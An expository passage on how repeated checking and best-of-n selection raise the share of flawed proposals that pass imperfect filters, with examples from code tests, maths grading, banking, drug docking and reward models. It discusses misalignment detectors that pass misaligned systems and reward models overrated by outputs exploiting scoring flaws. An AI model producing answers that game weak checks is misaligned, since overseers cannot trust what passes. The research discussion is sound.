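More readings can even raise the share of bad plans among those that pass. Suppose evasive plans pass 95% of the time, more often than good ones, which is quite possible if, for example, they look simpler than honest plans that mention their risks. The bad share is then 2.4% after one reading and 1.8% after two, but it rises to 1.9% after three and 2.8% after ten. It rises because, from the third reading on, the filter removes a larger share of the remaining good plans than of the remaining bad ones.

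In Iyengar's data, repeated checking helped in one setting and failed in another. Each check called one of eight AI judges at random, and the majority verdict determined whether an answer was accepted. On the competition mathematics problems described earlier, where many wrong answers convinced most of the judges, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, presumably because fewer of them convinced most of the judges. A majority vote is more forgiving than a requirement to pass every check, but under either rule, repetition helps only against errors that the next check is likely to catch.

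Biologists encounter the same problem in phage display, a method of finding peptides (short chains of amino acids) that stick to a chosen target. They expose a large collection of viruses carrying different peptides to the target, wash away those that don't stick, let the rest multiply, and usually repeat the process several times. This should increase the share of peptides that bind the target, but it also increases the share of any that stick to the plastic dish or come from viruses that multiply faster. *Discovery of a polystyrene binding peptide isolated from phage display library* describes how researchers became suspicious when searches with three different proteins produced the same peptide, which turned out to be binding to polystyrene.

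More rounds with the same dish would have favoured that peptide further. *PHASTpep*, which presents software for analysing such searches, reports peptides that became more common in every search, whatever the target. Without searches against other targets for comparison, these peptides would have looked like good results.

### Why more proposals do not change the mix

The calculations about a single reading did not use the total number of proposals. In the example, about 2.2% of accepted plans are bad whether the reviewer reads 10,000 plans or a million.

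The same holds if the user stops at the first acceptance. Suppose the reviewer rejects nine plans and accepts the tenth. For a random generator working on one fixed problem, the nine rejections have no effect on what the tenth plan is like. It has a 2.2% chance of being bad, just as the first plan would have had if the reviewer had accepted it. Choosing at random among several accepted plans gives the same result. Iyengar notes in the proof that we can imagine all the plans arriving in random order, so a random choice among the accepted ones is equivalent to taking the first.

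The number of proposals does affect whether the reviewer accepts anything. With *n* proposals and an average pass probability *m*,

chance of ending up with a bad proposal = bad share of accepted proposals × (1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ).

The part in brackets is the chance of at least one acceptance. In the example, a user who submits a single plan has a 54% chance of getting a good plan, a 1.2% chance of getting a bad one, and a 45% chance of getting nothing. With up to ten plans, the chances are 97.8% for a good plan and 2.2% for a bad one, and further plans make almost no difference. The risk of a bad plan rises only because the user is more likely to get any plan at all. By contrast, if a reviewer keeps accepting plans, the risk of at least one bad acceptance reaches 70% after 100 plans.

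This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Suppose that 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, and that a stronger model is correct 85% of the time on its first try, without a filter. Stroebl and colleagues point out that in such a case, no number of attempts will let the weak model match the stronger one, even if the attempts cost nothing. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but not that a passing program is correct.

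The post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* applies the same reasoning to AI development. In its example, developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, and a random idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned system, roughly one that behaves as its developers intend. 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass the developers' test. If the developers throw away each system that fails and try another idea, the first system to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many failed before it. The post contrasts this with training a system to pass the test, which changes the proposals themselves. According to the post, trying new ideas until one passes helps little when the test is poor and good ideas are rare. If 1% of systems are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has only a 2% chance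 of being aligned.

These results assume that the proposals are drawn independently from a mix that stays the same. Iyengar notes that near-duplicate answers break this assumption, and that the error may be largest when there are many samples. Uncertainty about the problem can break it too. A commenter on the post objected that the ideas on the list probably don't have independent 10% chances of working. Alignment may be easy, so that many of the ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. If the developers don't know which, each failed test is some evidence that alignment is hard, so a system that passes after a hundred failures deserves less trust than one that passes on the first try.

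## Is a proposal accepted after many rejections less trustworthy?

A proposal accepted after many rejections is often less trustworthy, even if the generator learns nothing from the rejections. As in the alignment example, each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, and on hard problems a larger share of the proposals that pass are bad.

Suppose a model works on 2,000 problems, half of them easy and half hard. Each attempt is correct with probability 50% on an easy problem and 1% on a hard one. The filter accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong answers. The model is a random generator, and it keeps trying each problem until the filter accepts an answer. These are the expected numbers at four of the attempts:

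| Attempt | Easy problems still open | Hard problems still open | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 510 | 75 | 87% |
| 2 | 475 | 941 | 247 | 58 | 81% |
| 5 | 51 | 782 | 33 | 40 | 45% |
| 10 | 1 | 576 | 6.4 | 28.5 | 18% |

The first attempt settles more than half of the easy problems but only 6% of the hard ones, so by the fifth attempt, 94% of the problems still open are hard. On any attempt, an accepted answer is correct 95% of the time if the problem is easy and 17% of the time if it is hard. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore starts near 95% and falls towards 17% with later attempts.

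As before, making more proposals does not change the mix of accepted proposals for any single problem in the table. The attempt number matters only because it is evidence of which problem one is looking at.

The calculation works for any number of problem types. Let *w* be the share of problems of a given type, *a* the chance that an attempt at one of them is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that the filter accepts an attempt at all. If the first acceptance comes at attempt *k*, it is correct with probability

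Σ *wa*(1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹ / Σ *ws*(1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹,

where the sums run over the types. The factor (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹ is the chance that a problem is still open, and it shrinks fastest for the problems that the model solves most easily.

### How fast the correct share falls

The decline is not peculiar to a world with two kinds of problem. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, prove a version of it for a continuous range of difficulty. They assume that the filter accepts every correct answer, that its miss rate *p* is the same on every problem, and that every success rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely beforehand. An answer that first passes at attempt *n* is then more likely to be wrong the larger *n* is. Under these assumptions the integral works out neatly:

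chance that the accepted answer is wrong = *np* / (1 + *np*).

At a miss rate of 5%, this gives an accepted answer a 5% chance of being wrong on the first attempt, 20% on the fifth, 33% on the tenth and 50% on the twentieth. An accepted answer is as likely to be wrong as right when *n* reaches 1/*p*, which is also the average number of attempts it takes to get a false acceptance when every proposal is bad. Reliability declines more slowly than in the table because an even spread of difficulty includes many problems of medium difficulty and few that are nearly impossible.

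So far we have assumed that we know how reliable the filter is but not how often proposals are good. The conclusion can reverse if we know how often proposals are good but not how reliable the filter is. Suppose 10% of proposals are good, and an unfamiliar reviewer is equally likely to be strict, accepting 1% of bad proposals, or lax, accepting 20%. Either would accept every good one. If the reviewer accepts the first proposal, it has a 51% chance of being good. If the reviewer rejects nine and accepts the tenth, the chance is 76%, because a lax reviewer has only a 5% chance of rejecting nine in a row. A run of rejections can therefore make the eventual acceptance more trustworthy when it is mainly evidence that the reviewer is strict.

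The filter may also be stricter on some problems than on others. Iyengar found that an AI model judging software fixes was more lenient on easy tasks, and allowing for this roughly halved the error in forecasts of how many tasks would end with a correct fix. Being stricter on hard problems makes the decline smaller. If the filter in the example accepted only 2% of wrong answers on hard problems, a third of the answers it accepted on them would be correct, compared with 17%.

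### The ceiling on repeated attempts

For a single problem, Iyengar gives the probability of ending up with a correct answer after up to *N* attempts as

*S*_N = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

This mirrors the earlier formula for ending up with a bad proposal. As *N* grows, success levels off at *a*/*s*, the filter's precision on that problem. For a set of problems, we average *S*_N over them. In the example, the results depend on how many attempts the model may make at each problem:

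| Attempts allowed | Problems with a correct answer | Problems with a wrong answer | Problems with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| No limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% |

Going from ten attempts to no limit adds correct answers on 4.6% of the problems and wrong answers on 22.5%. The first few attempts add far more correct answers for each wrong one. Iyengar proves that with *N* attempts, a leaky filter loses at most *N* times its average miss rate, compared with a filter that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. With five attempts and a miss rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most half a percentage point, which is negligible for most purposes.

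Stroebl and colleagues measured such ceilings for models that write code, using two sets of short programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the filter, and a program counted as correct if it also passed a much larger test suite. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. A model's ceiling is the share of its passing programs that were correct, averaged over exercises. Weaker models had lower ceilings on both sets. In many cases the ceiling was lower than the accuracy of a much stronger model, such as GPT-4o, on a single attempt with no filter.

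Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the exercises less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass limited tests. Weaker models also write many more wrong programs, which alone might explain the gap between strong and weak models, as in the earlier comparison of generators. The gap came mostly from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the gap was larger on these exercises. The true ceilings could be even lower, since the larger test suites may also have passed some faulty programs.

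### When to stop trying

A ceiling alone doesn't justify stopping early, because more attempts never reduce the number of correct answers. Stopping early makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*C*, and no answer is worth 0. Ignoring the resources each attempt uses, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than *C*/(1 + *C*) of the answers accepted at that attempt are correct.

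In the example, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the model should stop after four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and the model should stop after two. If it does eight times as much, the threshold is 89%. The first attempt doesn't reach that, so the model should not attempt the problems.

Stroebl and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, ran the same calculation on real programs. For each HumanEval exercise, they went through a model's 200 programs in random order, took the first that passed the basic tests, and scored it with the larger suite. They repeated this 1,000 times for each attempt limit, with cost ratios of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a ratio of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, which came from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Code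 Llama families. At high enough ratios, the best limit was zero attempts.

As in the two-type example, the cause was that most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, Stroebl and colleagues summarised the data as 58% easy exercises, on which 87% of its programs were correct, and 42% hard ones, on which 13% were. The basic tests passed a quarter of the wrong programs. These figures imply that a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% when the first pass comes on the second attempt and 42% when it comes on the third. In this simplified version, the best limit was three attempts or fewer at cost ratios between 0.7 and 2. At a ratio of 10, the best limit was zero for almost every model in the study.

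The bad share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models. The best limit on attempts was much higher for the latter models, especially when wrong programs did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason. These models may have solved even their easier exercises less reliably, so that those exercises stayed open longer. In the example, lowering the success rate on easy problems from 50% to 20% makes the correct share 70% at the first attempt, 59% at the fifth and 42% at the tenth, instead of 87%, 45% and 18%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

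The filter was also unusually convenient because Stroebl and colleagues left out exercises where the basic tests rejected a program that the larger suite accepted. If a filter often rejects good work, a rejection is weaker evidence that the problem is hard, so the decline would be slower, although the ceiling would be lower.

### Mathematical answers that took longer to find

Rao and colleagues checked their prediction with human graders. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and the filter accepted any solution whose final answer matched the answer key. The researchers then sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. In the two later groups, every solution before that point had failed. Three mathematicians with doctorates graded 100 accepted solutions from each group without knowing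 which group each came from. Two AI judges graded 1,000 from each group.

| Graded by | Bad share, 2 attempts | Bad share, 3–4 attempts | Bad share, 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% almost certainly isn't. The table leaves out problems that the model got right on both of its first two attempts, so the full difference between easy and hard problems is probably larger.

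These solutions count as "bad" even though their final answers matched the key, so most of them presumably failed because the reasoning didn't support the answer. One of the paper's examples goes through irrelevant steps and then states the result. That may not matter to someone who only wants the number, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants a proof or plans to train another model on the solutions.

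Both AI judges found the same upward trend as the mathematicians, but only about a quarter to a half as many bad solutions. They may have missed flaws that the mathematicians caught, or the mathematicians may have been stricter about skipped steps. Each solution had only one human grader, so the data don't show how closely two mathematicians would have agreed. Either way, a team using an AI judge to measure how many bad solutions pass this filter would have greatly underestimated the number, despite finding the right trend.

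*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers with flawed reasoning across different models, problem sets and sampling methods, and drawing more samples did not eliminate them. The usual measure of repeated sampling, which counts a problem as solved if any of *N* answers matches the key, was especially prone to counting these solutions.

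### Hopeless problems that appear solved

A false acceptance can also end work on a problem that is still unsolved. *Give Up to Get More* simulated this using stored answers to sets of problems. Each set shared a budget that averaged 16 attempts per problem, and attempts on a problem stopped once the filter accepted an answer, right or wrong. One policy rotated through the open problems. Another concentrated on problems that looked solvable based on a related model's record on the same problems.

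On competition mathematics with a very small model, Pythia-1.4B, the rotation policy solved about 14% of the problems when the filter made no errors, and the targeted policy solved about 11 percentage points more. That advantage shrank to 10 points at a miss rate of 1%, to 7 at 2%, and to 0.6 at 5%. The advantage did not shrink when the filter wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers.

This happened because the stored answers contained no correct solution for 64% of these problems. At a 5% miss rate, a problem that receives 16 wrong answers has a 56% chance of leaving the pool with one of them accepted. Under the rotation policy, false acceptances therefore removed problems with no correct stored answer and freed attempts for the others, as the targeted policy was supposed to do. But many of the problems that left the pool were not solved. A 5% miss rate is large compared with the model's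 average success rate, which was between 1% and 9% on the hard sets in this experiment. A filter that is good enough for a strong model may therefore be useless for a weak one working on the same problems.

### When the good proposals run out

So far, we have assumed that the supply of good answers to a given problem stays constant. In a search for new theorems or molecules, it shrinks because each discovery counts only once. The easy discoveries come first, and after that the generator mostly repeats them or produces bad candidates. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call the result a contamination trap. They model a system that generates candidates, filters them, stores those that pass and retrains on them, but the trap does not require retraining.

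Let *M* be the share of proposals that are good and new, *U* the share that are bad, *r* the probability that the filter accepts a good one, and *p* its miss rate, as before. When repeats within a batch are rare, the bad share of the new acceptances is approximately

*pU* / (*rM* + *pU*).

Suppose half of all proposals are bad, and the filter accepts every good proposal and 1% of the bad ones. Early on, 30% of proposals might be good and new, in which case 1.6% of new acceptances are bad. When only 1% of proposals are good and new, 33% of new acceptances are bad, and at 0.1% the bad share is 83%, even though the filter is just as accurate as before. To keep the bad share at 10%, the filter could accept only about 0.2% of bad proposals when 1% of proposals are good and new, and about 0.02% when 0.1% are.

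Avestimehr and colleagues assume that a few discoveries are common and most are rare. The *j*-th most common occurs with a frequency proportional to *j* raised to the power −α, where α is greater than 1. The number of proposals needed for *D* different discoveries then grows in proportion to *D* raised to the power α. If α is 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many proposals. This also means a hundred times as many bad acceptances if the miss rate and the share of bad proposals stay constant.

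These are mathematical results, and the paper does not test them on a working system. They count a good proposal only when it is new, but a bad one every time the filter accepts it. If only a few bad proposals can pass, and the generator keeps repeating them, someone who discards duplicates would run out of false discoveries too. Most fields have many more ways to be wrong than to be right, so the true discoveries would probably run out first.

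Even someone who knew exactly how hard the search was, including every success rate, should trust the later discoveries less, because the proportion of good proposals has actually fallen.

### One proposal, many filters

Sometimes the earlier rejections concern the very same proposal. If ten research teams test one hypothesis, a false hypothesis gets ten chances to pass. Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), works out how far to trust a claim that at least one of *n* independent teams has confirmed. Let *R* be the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those the teams test. Let α now stand for the chance that a test of a false hypothesis gives a statistically significant result, which is the miss rate, and β for the chance that a test of a true one does not. Rearranged slightly, the share of such claims that are true is

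*R*(1 − βⁿ) / (*R*(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

Suppose one hypothesis in five is true, so that *R* is 1/4, and each team has a 5% chance of confirming a false hypothesis and an 80% chance of confirming a true one. With one team, 80% of the confirmed claims are true. With five teams, 52% are true, and with ten, 38%. Extra teams add little to the chance that a true hypothesis is confirmed, because the first team already confirms most of them, but ten teams raise the chance that at least one confirms a false hypothesis from 5% to 40%. As the number of teams grows, the share of confirmed claims that are true approaches 20%, the share of hypotheses that were true before testing. Ioannidis concludes that findings are less likely to be true in fields where more teams are competing, other things being equal.

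A positive result is misleading when considered without the other tests. If all ten teams reported their results and only one was positive, the hypothesis would almost certainly be false, since a true one would hardly ever fail nine tests out of ten at these rates. If at least three were positive, the hypothesis would have a 96% chance of being true. Ioannidis argues that teams have good reason to publish their positive results first, and negative results may become interesting only after another team has claimed a positive one. The formula leaves out bias, which makes a positive result even less trustworthy, and assumes that the teams don't share the same errors.

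Banks face this problem with borrowers. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models several banks that screen loan applicants with imperfect, independent tests. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, and the lower the average quality of those who get credit.

Suppose 80% of applicants are good risks, and each bank accepts 90% of the good risks and 20% of the bad. If there is only one bank, 5% of borrowers are bad risks. If there are five banks, and applicants try them in random order until one accepts, 14% of borrowers are bad risks. Because bad risks apply to more banks on average, they are 20% of applicants but 43% of the applications each bank receives, so each bank faces a worse pool than it would alone. If a bank knew that the other four had refused an applicant, it should put the probability that the applicant is a bad risk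 above 99%, even if the applicant passed its own test.

Economists call this a winner's curse, because the bank that wins the customer may have won only by making a mistake the others avoided. Prices add to the effect. Broecker shows that if all banks charge the same interest rate, each has an incentive to charge slightly less. Applicants who pass several banks' tests can choose the cheapest lender, so that lender gets more of the applicants every bank would accept, and the others get more of those some bank has refused.

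*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) presents the first empirical evidence that rejected applicants worsen the pool for other banks. Loan losses were higher at newer banks and in markets with more competitors. A new bank is an obvious place to apply for people whom established banks have turned down, but new banks may also lose more money because they are inexperienced.

Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026) explain that in a market with more banks, each bank has more reason to worry that others have already rejected its applicants, which can raise average interest rates. In Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, Fracassi suggests that a very good small business might prefer a place with few banks, while one that has been refused everywhere might prefer a place with many. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene describe how banks screen more strictly in a downturn,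 which leaves more rejected applicants in the market and leads each bank to tighten its standards further to avoid the others' rejects.

One possible remedy is for the banks to make the same mistakes. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* considers the role of common filters, such as commercial credit scores, in reducing the problem. If every bank relies on the same score, an applicant rejected by one bank gains nothing by trying the others. In the example, the bad share of borrowers would stay at 5% however many banks there were. The drawback is that every bank would lend to any bad risk the score overlooks and turn away any good risk it wrongly rejects.

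## What changes when the most highly rated proposal is chosen?

A bank with money for only one loan would score all the applicants and lend to the one with the highest score, rather than to the first who passed its test. Language model researchers call this method best-of-*n*, where *n* is the number of proposals drawn and scored. The filter now ranks proposals instead of passing or rejecting each one, which makes the mix of proposals that get through depend on *n*.

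### How the threshold rises

The score needed to win rises with *n*. The winner is in the top share *x* of the generator's output, ranked by score, with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. This is the earlier formula for the risk of at least one bad acceptance, with *x* in place of the miss rate. Half of the time, the winner is in about the top 0.7/*n*, which is the top 0.7% for 100 proposals and the top 0.0007% for 100,000.

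If *r*(*u*) is the share of good proposals at rank *u*, then

chance that the winner is good = ∫ *r*(*u*) × *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ is the enrichment factor at rank *u*. With 100 proposals, it is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th, so almost everything depends on how good the top few percent are.

The enrichment factor never exceeds *n*. If a kind of proposal makes up one in 100,000 of the generator's output, it can be chosen from a set of 100 proposals at most 0.1% of the time, however high it scores. This limit protects small searches from rare faults, but it weakens as *n* grows.

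A common measure of how strongly best-of-n selects is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the winners and the generator's ordinary output. It is the average logarithm of the enrichment factor among the winners. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved:

divergence ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.4 for ten proposals, 3.6 for a hundred and 12.8 for a million. It is exact when no two proposals tie. Among the winners, log *u* then averages −1/*n*, so the logarithm of *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ averages log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

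Ties make the divergence smaller. Suppose the score is only "pass" or "fail", 10% of proposals pass, and the ranker breaks ties at random. If any proposals pass, best-of-*n* picks one of them at random, just as a gate would, so the divergence levels off at log 10, or about 2.3, as *n* grows. The composition of the winners keeps changing with *n* only if the scores distinguish between proposals that pass.

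The divergence measures how far selection has moved from the generator's usual output, but not whether the move was good. Wahi shows that if the scoring errors all lie within a range of width *w*, the average error can change by at most *w* times the square root of half the divergence. For best-of-10 this limit is 84% of *w*. From best-of-20 onwards it is more than *w*, which is uninformative because the average error can't change by more than *w* anyway. A large shift can also be harmless if it leads to proposals that the ranker scores accurately, while a small shift towards a flaw that is already common can do harm.

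### Overrated winners and broken scores

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways that selecting strongly for a high score can go wrong. In its basic setting, a regulator cannot observe the real goal, so it accepts anything that scores above a threshold on some metric. Raising that threshold has much the same effect as raising *n*.

A regressional Goodhart effect occurs because the score is partly noise. In the simplest model, the score is the true quality plus a normally distributed error, so a proposal with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. If quality and error vary equally and both average zero, a proposal that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. The winner is overrated, and more so as *n* grows, but it is still the best choice because a higher score always means higher expected quality. Manheim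 and Garrabrant point out that no inexact metric can avoid this effect.

An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when score and quality are related differently at extreme scores than in the cases where people learned to trust the score. One cause is a scoring rule that is too simple, such as a straight line that fits ordinary cases well but is badly wrong far outside them. Another is that a different process produces the extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can tolerate, so its highest readings no longer have the usual relationship to wind damage.

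The regressional effect explains why the winner is usually worse than its rating suggests. It does not explain why selecting harder would produce a worse winner, which never happens in this simple model. Harder selection produces a worse winner only if quality falls somewhere near the top of the ranking, which is an extremal effect.

A random generator will produce both effects, even if nobody is trying to fool the ranker. In the adversarial kind, another party with different goals responds to the metric. Suppose a score rises with quality and polish, and a supplier writes polished proposals that favour the supplier and plain ones that do the opposite. The proposals favour nobody on average, so checking the batch average reveals no bias. But the highest scorers are mostly polished, so most of them favour the supplier. Manheim and Garrabrant give a mathematical version in which the correlation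 with the other party's goal is zero until the regulator selects on the score. Selection alone does not produce their remaining category, the causal kind, in which an intervention changes the relationship between metric and goal, such as a teacher altering grades.

### One artefact in 100,000

A very small number of proposals can cause an extremal effect. Suppose that ordinary proposals have scores that follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One proposal in 100,000 is an artefact, meaning that it scores highly only because of a flaw in the scoring. Artefacts have scores around 6, also with a standard deviation of 1. In 100 million proposals, there are 1,000 artefacts, and we can count how many proposals of each kind exceed a given score:

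| Score above | Ordinary proposals | Artefacts | Artefact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135,000 | 999 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 3,167 | 977 | 24% |
| 5 | 29 | 841 | 97% |

The number of ordinary proposals falls by a factor of more than 4,000 between the first row and the last, but most of the artefacts remain. Someone who validated the score by checking proposals scoring above 3 would find hardly any artefacts and might reasonably conclude that the score worked.

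Suppose that in best-of-n, half of the variation in ordinary scores reflects real quality, as in the regressional example, and artefacts have an average quality of zero, the same as a proposal picked at random.

| Proposals | Chance that an artefact wins | Average quality of the winner | Average quality without artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
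| 10,000 | 9% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 61% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The right-hand column shows the regressional effect alone. Quality is always half the winning score, and it rises more and more slowly but never falls. With artefacts, quality peaks at around 7,000 proposals and then falls sharply, while the winning score keeps rising throughout. With a million proposals, the winning score is about 7.5 on average, but the winner is no better than a proposal drawn at random.

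Fixing most of the artefacts postpones the collapse. If they were ten times rarer, average quality would peak at about 2.0 after just under 60,000 proposals, instead of about 1.8 after 7,000. This makes little difference to someone who can generate a billion proposals.

### Light and heavy tails

Artefacts are a separate group in this example, but ordinary random error can have a similar effect if very large errors are common enough. The effect depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A normal distribution has light tails, so errors ten standard deviations from the mean practically never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly, often in inverse proportion to a power of the error's size.

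Suppose a proposal's score is the sum of its quality and an error, and quality has a standard normal distribution. A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or from a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If the error is also standard normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are far more probable than one extraordinary value. If instead the probability density of large errors falls with the fourth power of their size, an error of 10 is only 16 times less likely than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is still about 270,000 times less likely than a quality of 0. The uneven split is then about 17,000 times as likely as the even one, so a proposal with an extreme score is almost certainly an average one with a huge error.

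Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for language models trained against a reward model, an AI model that scores answers in place of people. Training usually includes a penalty for diverging from the original model. If the reward model's errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can bring arbitrarily high true quality. If they have heavy tails, some trained models earn arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the original. The penalty doesn't prevent this because a model can diverge only slightly and still produce a few answers that the reward model vastly overrates.

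Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs to existing reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring about those models. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

Light tails are not enough of a safeguard either. Both groups in the artefact example have normal distributions, yet the quality of the winner still collapses because an artefact's score is unrelated to its quality. A test of how fast the scores thin out might miss such a small group, especially in a sample of only a few thousand proposals.

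### Searching billions of molecules

Drug discovery uses this kind of selection on a very large scale. In molecular docking, a program fits a model of each molecule in a catalogue into the binding site of a protein and scores the fit. Chemists then make and test a few dozen or a few hundred of the high scorers. In 2016, they could choose from about 3.5 million readily available molecules. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, suppliers now list close to 100 billion and could make more than 4 trillion on demand.

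Chemists have measured how the top-ranked molecules change as the library grows. They docked between about 340 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, which are proteins that receive chemical signals, and then drew random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in library size. The very best scores improved faster, but because of gaps in the scoring rather than an unusually good fit. When the library for the sigma-2 receptor reached 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places.

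If 0.001% of molecules are artefacts, a library of a million has ten of them, which could take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion has 10,000, which could fill the top 100. The chemists can still test only a hundred or so molecules, so a larger library doesn't help them reach the good ones further down.

Docking also shows the difference between the two Goodhart effects. Because the scoring is approximate, many molecules get somewhat too favourable scores, and these are spread fairly evenly through the ranking, which is a regressional effect. The artefacts are rare, concentrated at the top of the ranking, and almost absent below the top 100,000. Their causes differ between proteins: for the D4 dopamine receptor, most were molecules bent into strained shapes, while for sigma-2 some were given too small a penalty for leaving the surrounding water. Fixing one flaw in the scoring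 therefore doesn't guarantee a ranking free of artefacts for the next protein.

Yet larger libraries have also produced drug candidates that did better in laboratory tests. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) compared a library of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion in a search for molecules that bind to a receptor involved in immune and inflammatory responses.

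| | 7 million molecules | 2.6 billion molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules tested | 34 | 290 |
| Confirmed binders | 6 | 49 |
| Hit rate | about 17% | about 17% |
| Effect on the receptor's signalling | none measurable | strong in several of the best binders |

The best molecule from the larger library bound at least 14 times as tightly as the best from the smaller one. The overall hit rates were practically the same, and the improvement that Rachman and colleagues report was among the highest-scoring molecules. Only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested, so its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. The two searches also used different structures of the receptor, so library size was not the only difference between them. The ChemSTEP paper cites other side-by-side comparisons in which both hit rates and potency improved with library size.

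These results are compatible with the growth of artefacts because the chemists did not test the top of the raw ranking. In the search of 2.6 billion molecules, about 164 million had good enough docking scores. Rachman and colleagues removed strained molecules, a known kind of artefact, and required particular contacts with the receptor, which left 75,003 molecules. They sorted these into 4,839 groups of similar molecules and chose 327 molecules by eye, of which the supplier was able to make 290. The docking score served mainly to exclude molecules that missed a high threshold, and the final selection relied on human judgement and other checks.

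A larger library contains many more real binders as well as more artefacts. In the cannabinoid search, the larger library had about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules as the smaller one. Chemists who can skip the thin layer of artefacts at the top of the ranking have many more good molecules to choose from just below it. One way to do this is to pick some molecules from each of several bands of the ranking, such as the top 100, the next 900 and so on down to the millionth. In simulations of large libraries, choosing 20 molecules from each of five bands cut the share of artefacts among the 100 selected from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Rescoring the top molecules with a second method may also help.

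The hit rate and the quality of the best hit can also change independently. A project needs only one or two good starting molecules, so a search that finds a much stronger binder is worthwhile even if five out of six candidates still fail. The failures are tolerable because the laboratory tests each candidate. Someone who had to use the top-ranked molecule without testing it would care much more about the artefacts. The laboratory tests are also imperfect. Of the eight molecules from the smaller library that initially seemed to bind, two were clumping together, which can imitate binding.

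### When more selection makes things worse

The standard experiment on this question comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes it as an artificial setup in which a fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges. The researchers trained other reward models on its preferences, then selected or trained language models against these imitations. True quality, as scored by the gold model, first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence and then fell, a decline researchers call reward-model overoptimisation.

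The square root has a simple explanation. The highest of *n* draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean when *n* is large, and log *n* is roughly the divergence of best-of-n plus one. Aouad and colleagues prove that a similar limit applies to how much an imitation can learn from a given amount of preference data. If σ is the spread in true quality between answers, *K* the divergence, and *M* the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, then in their model

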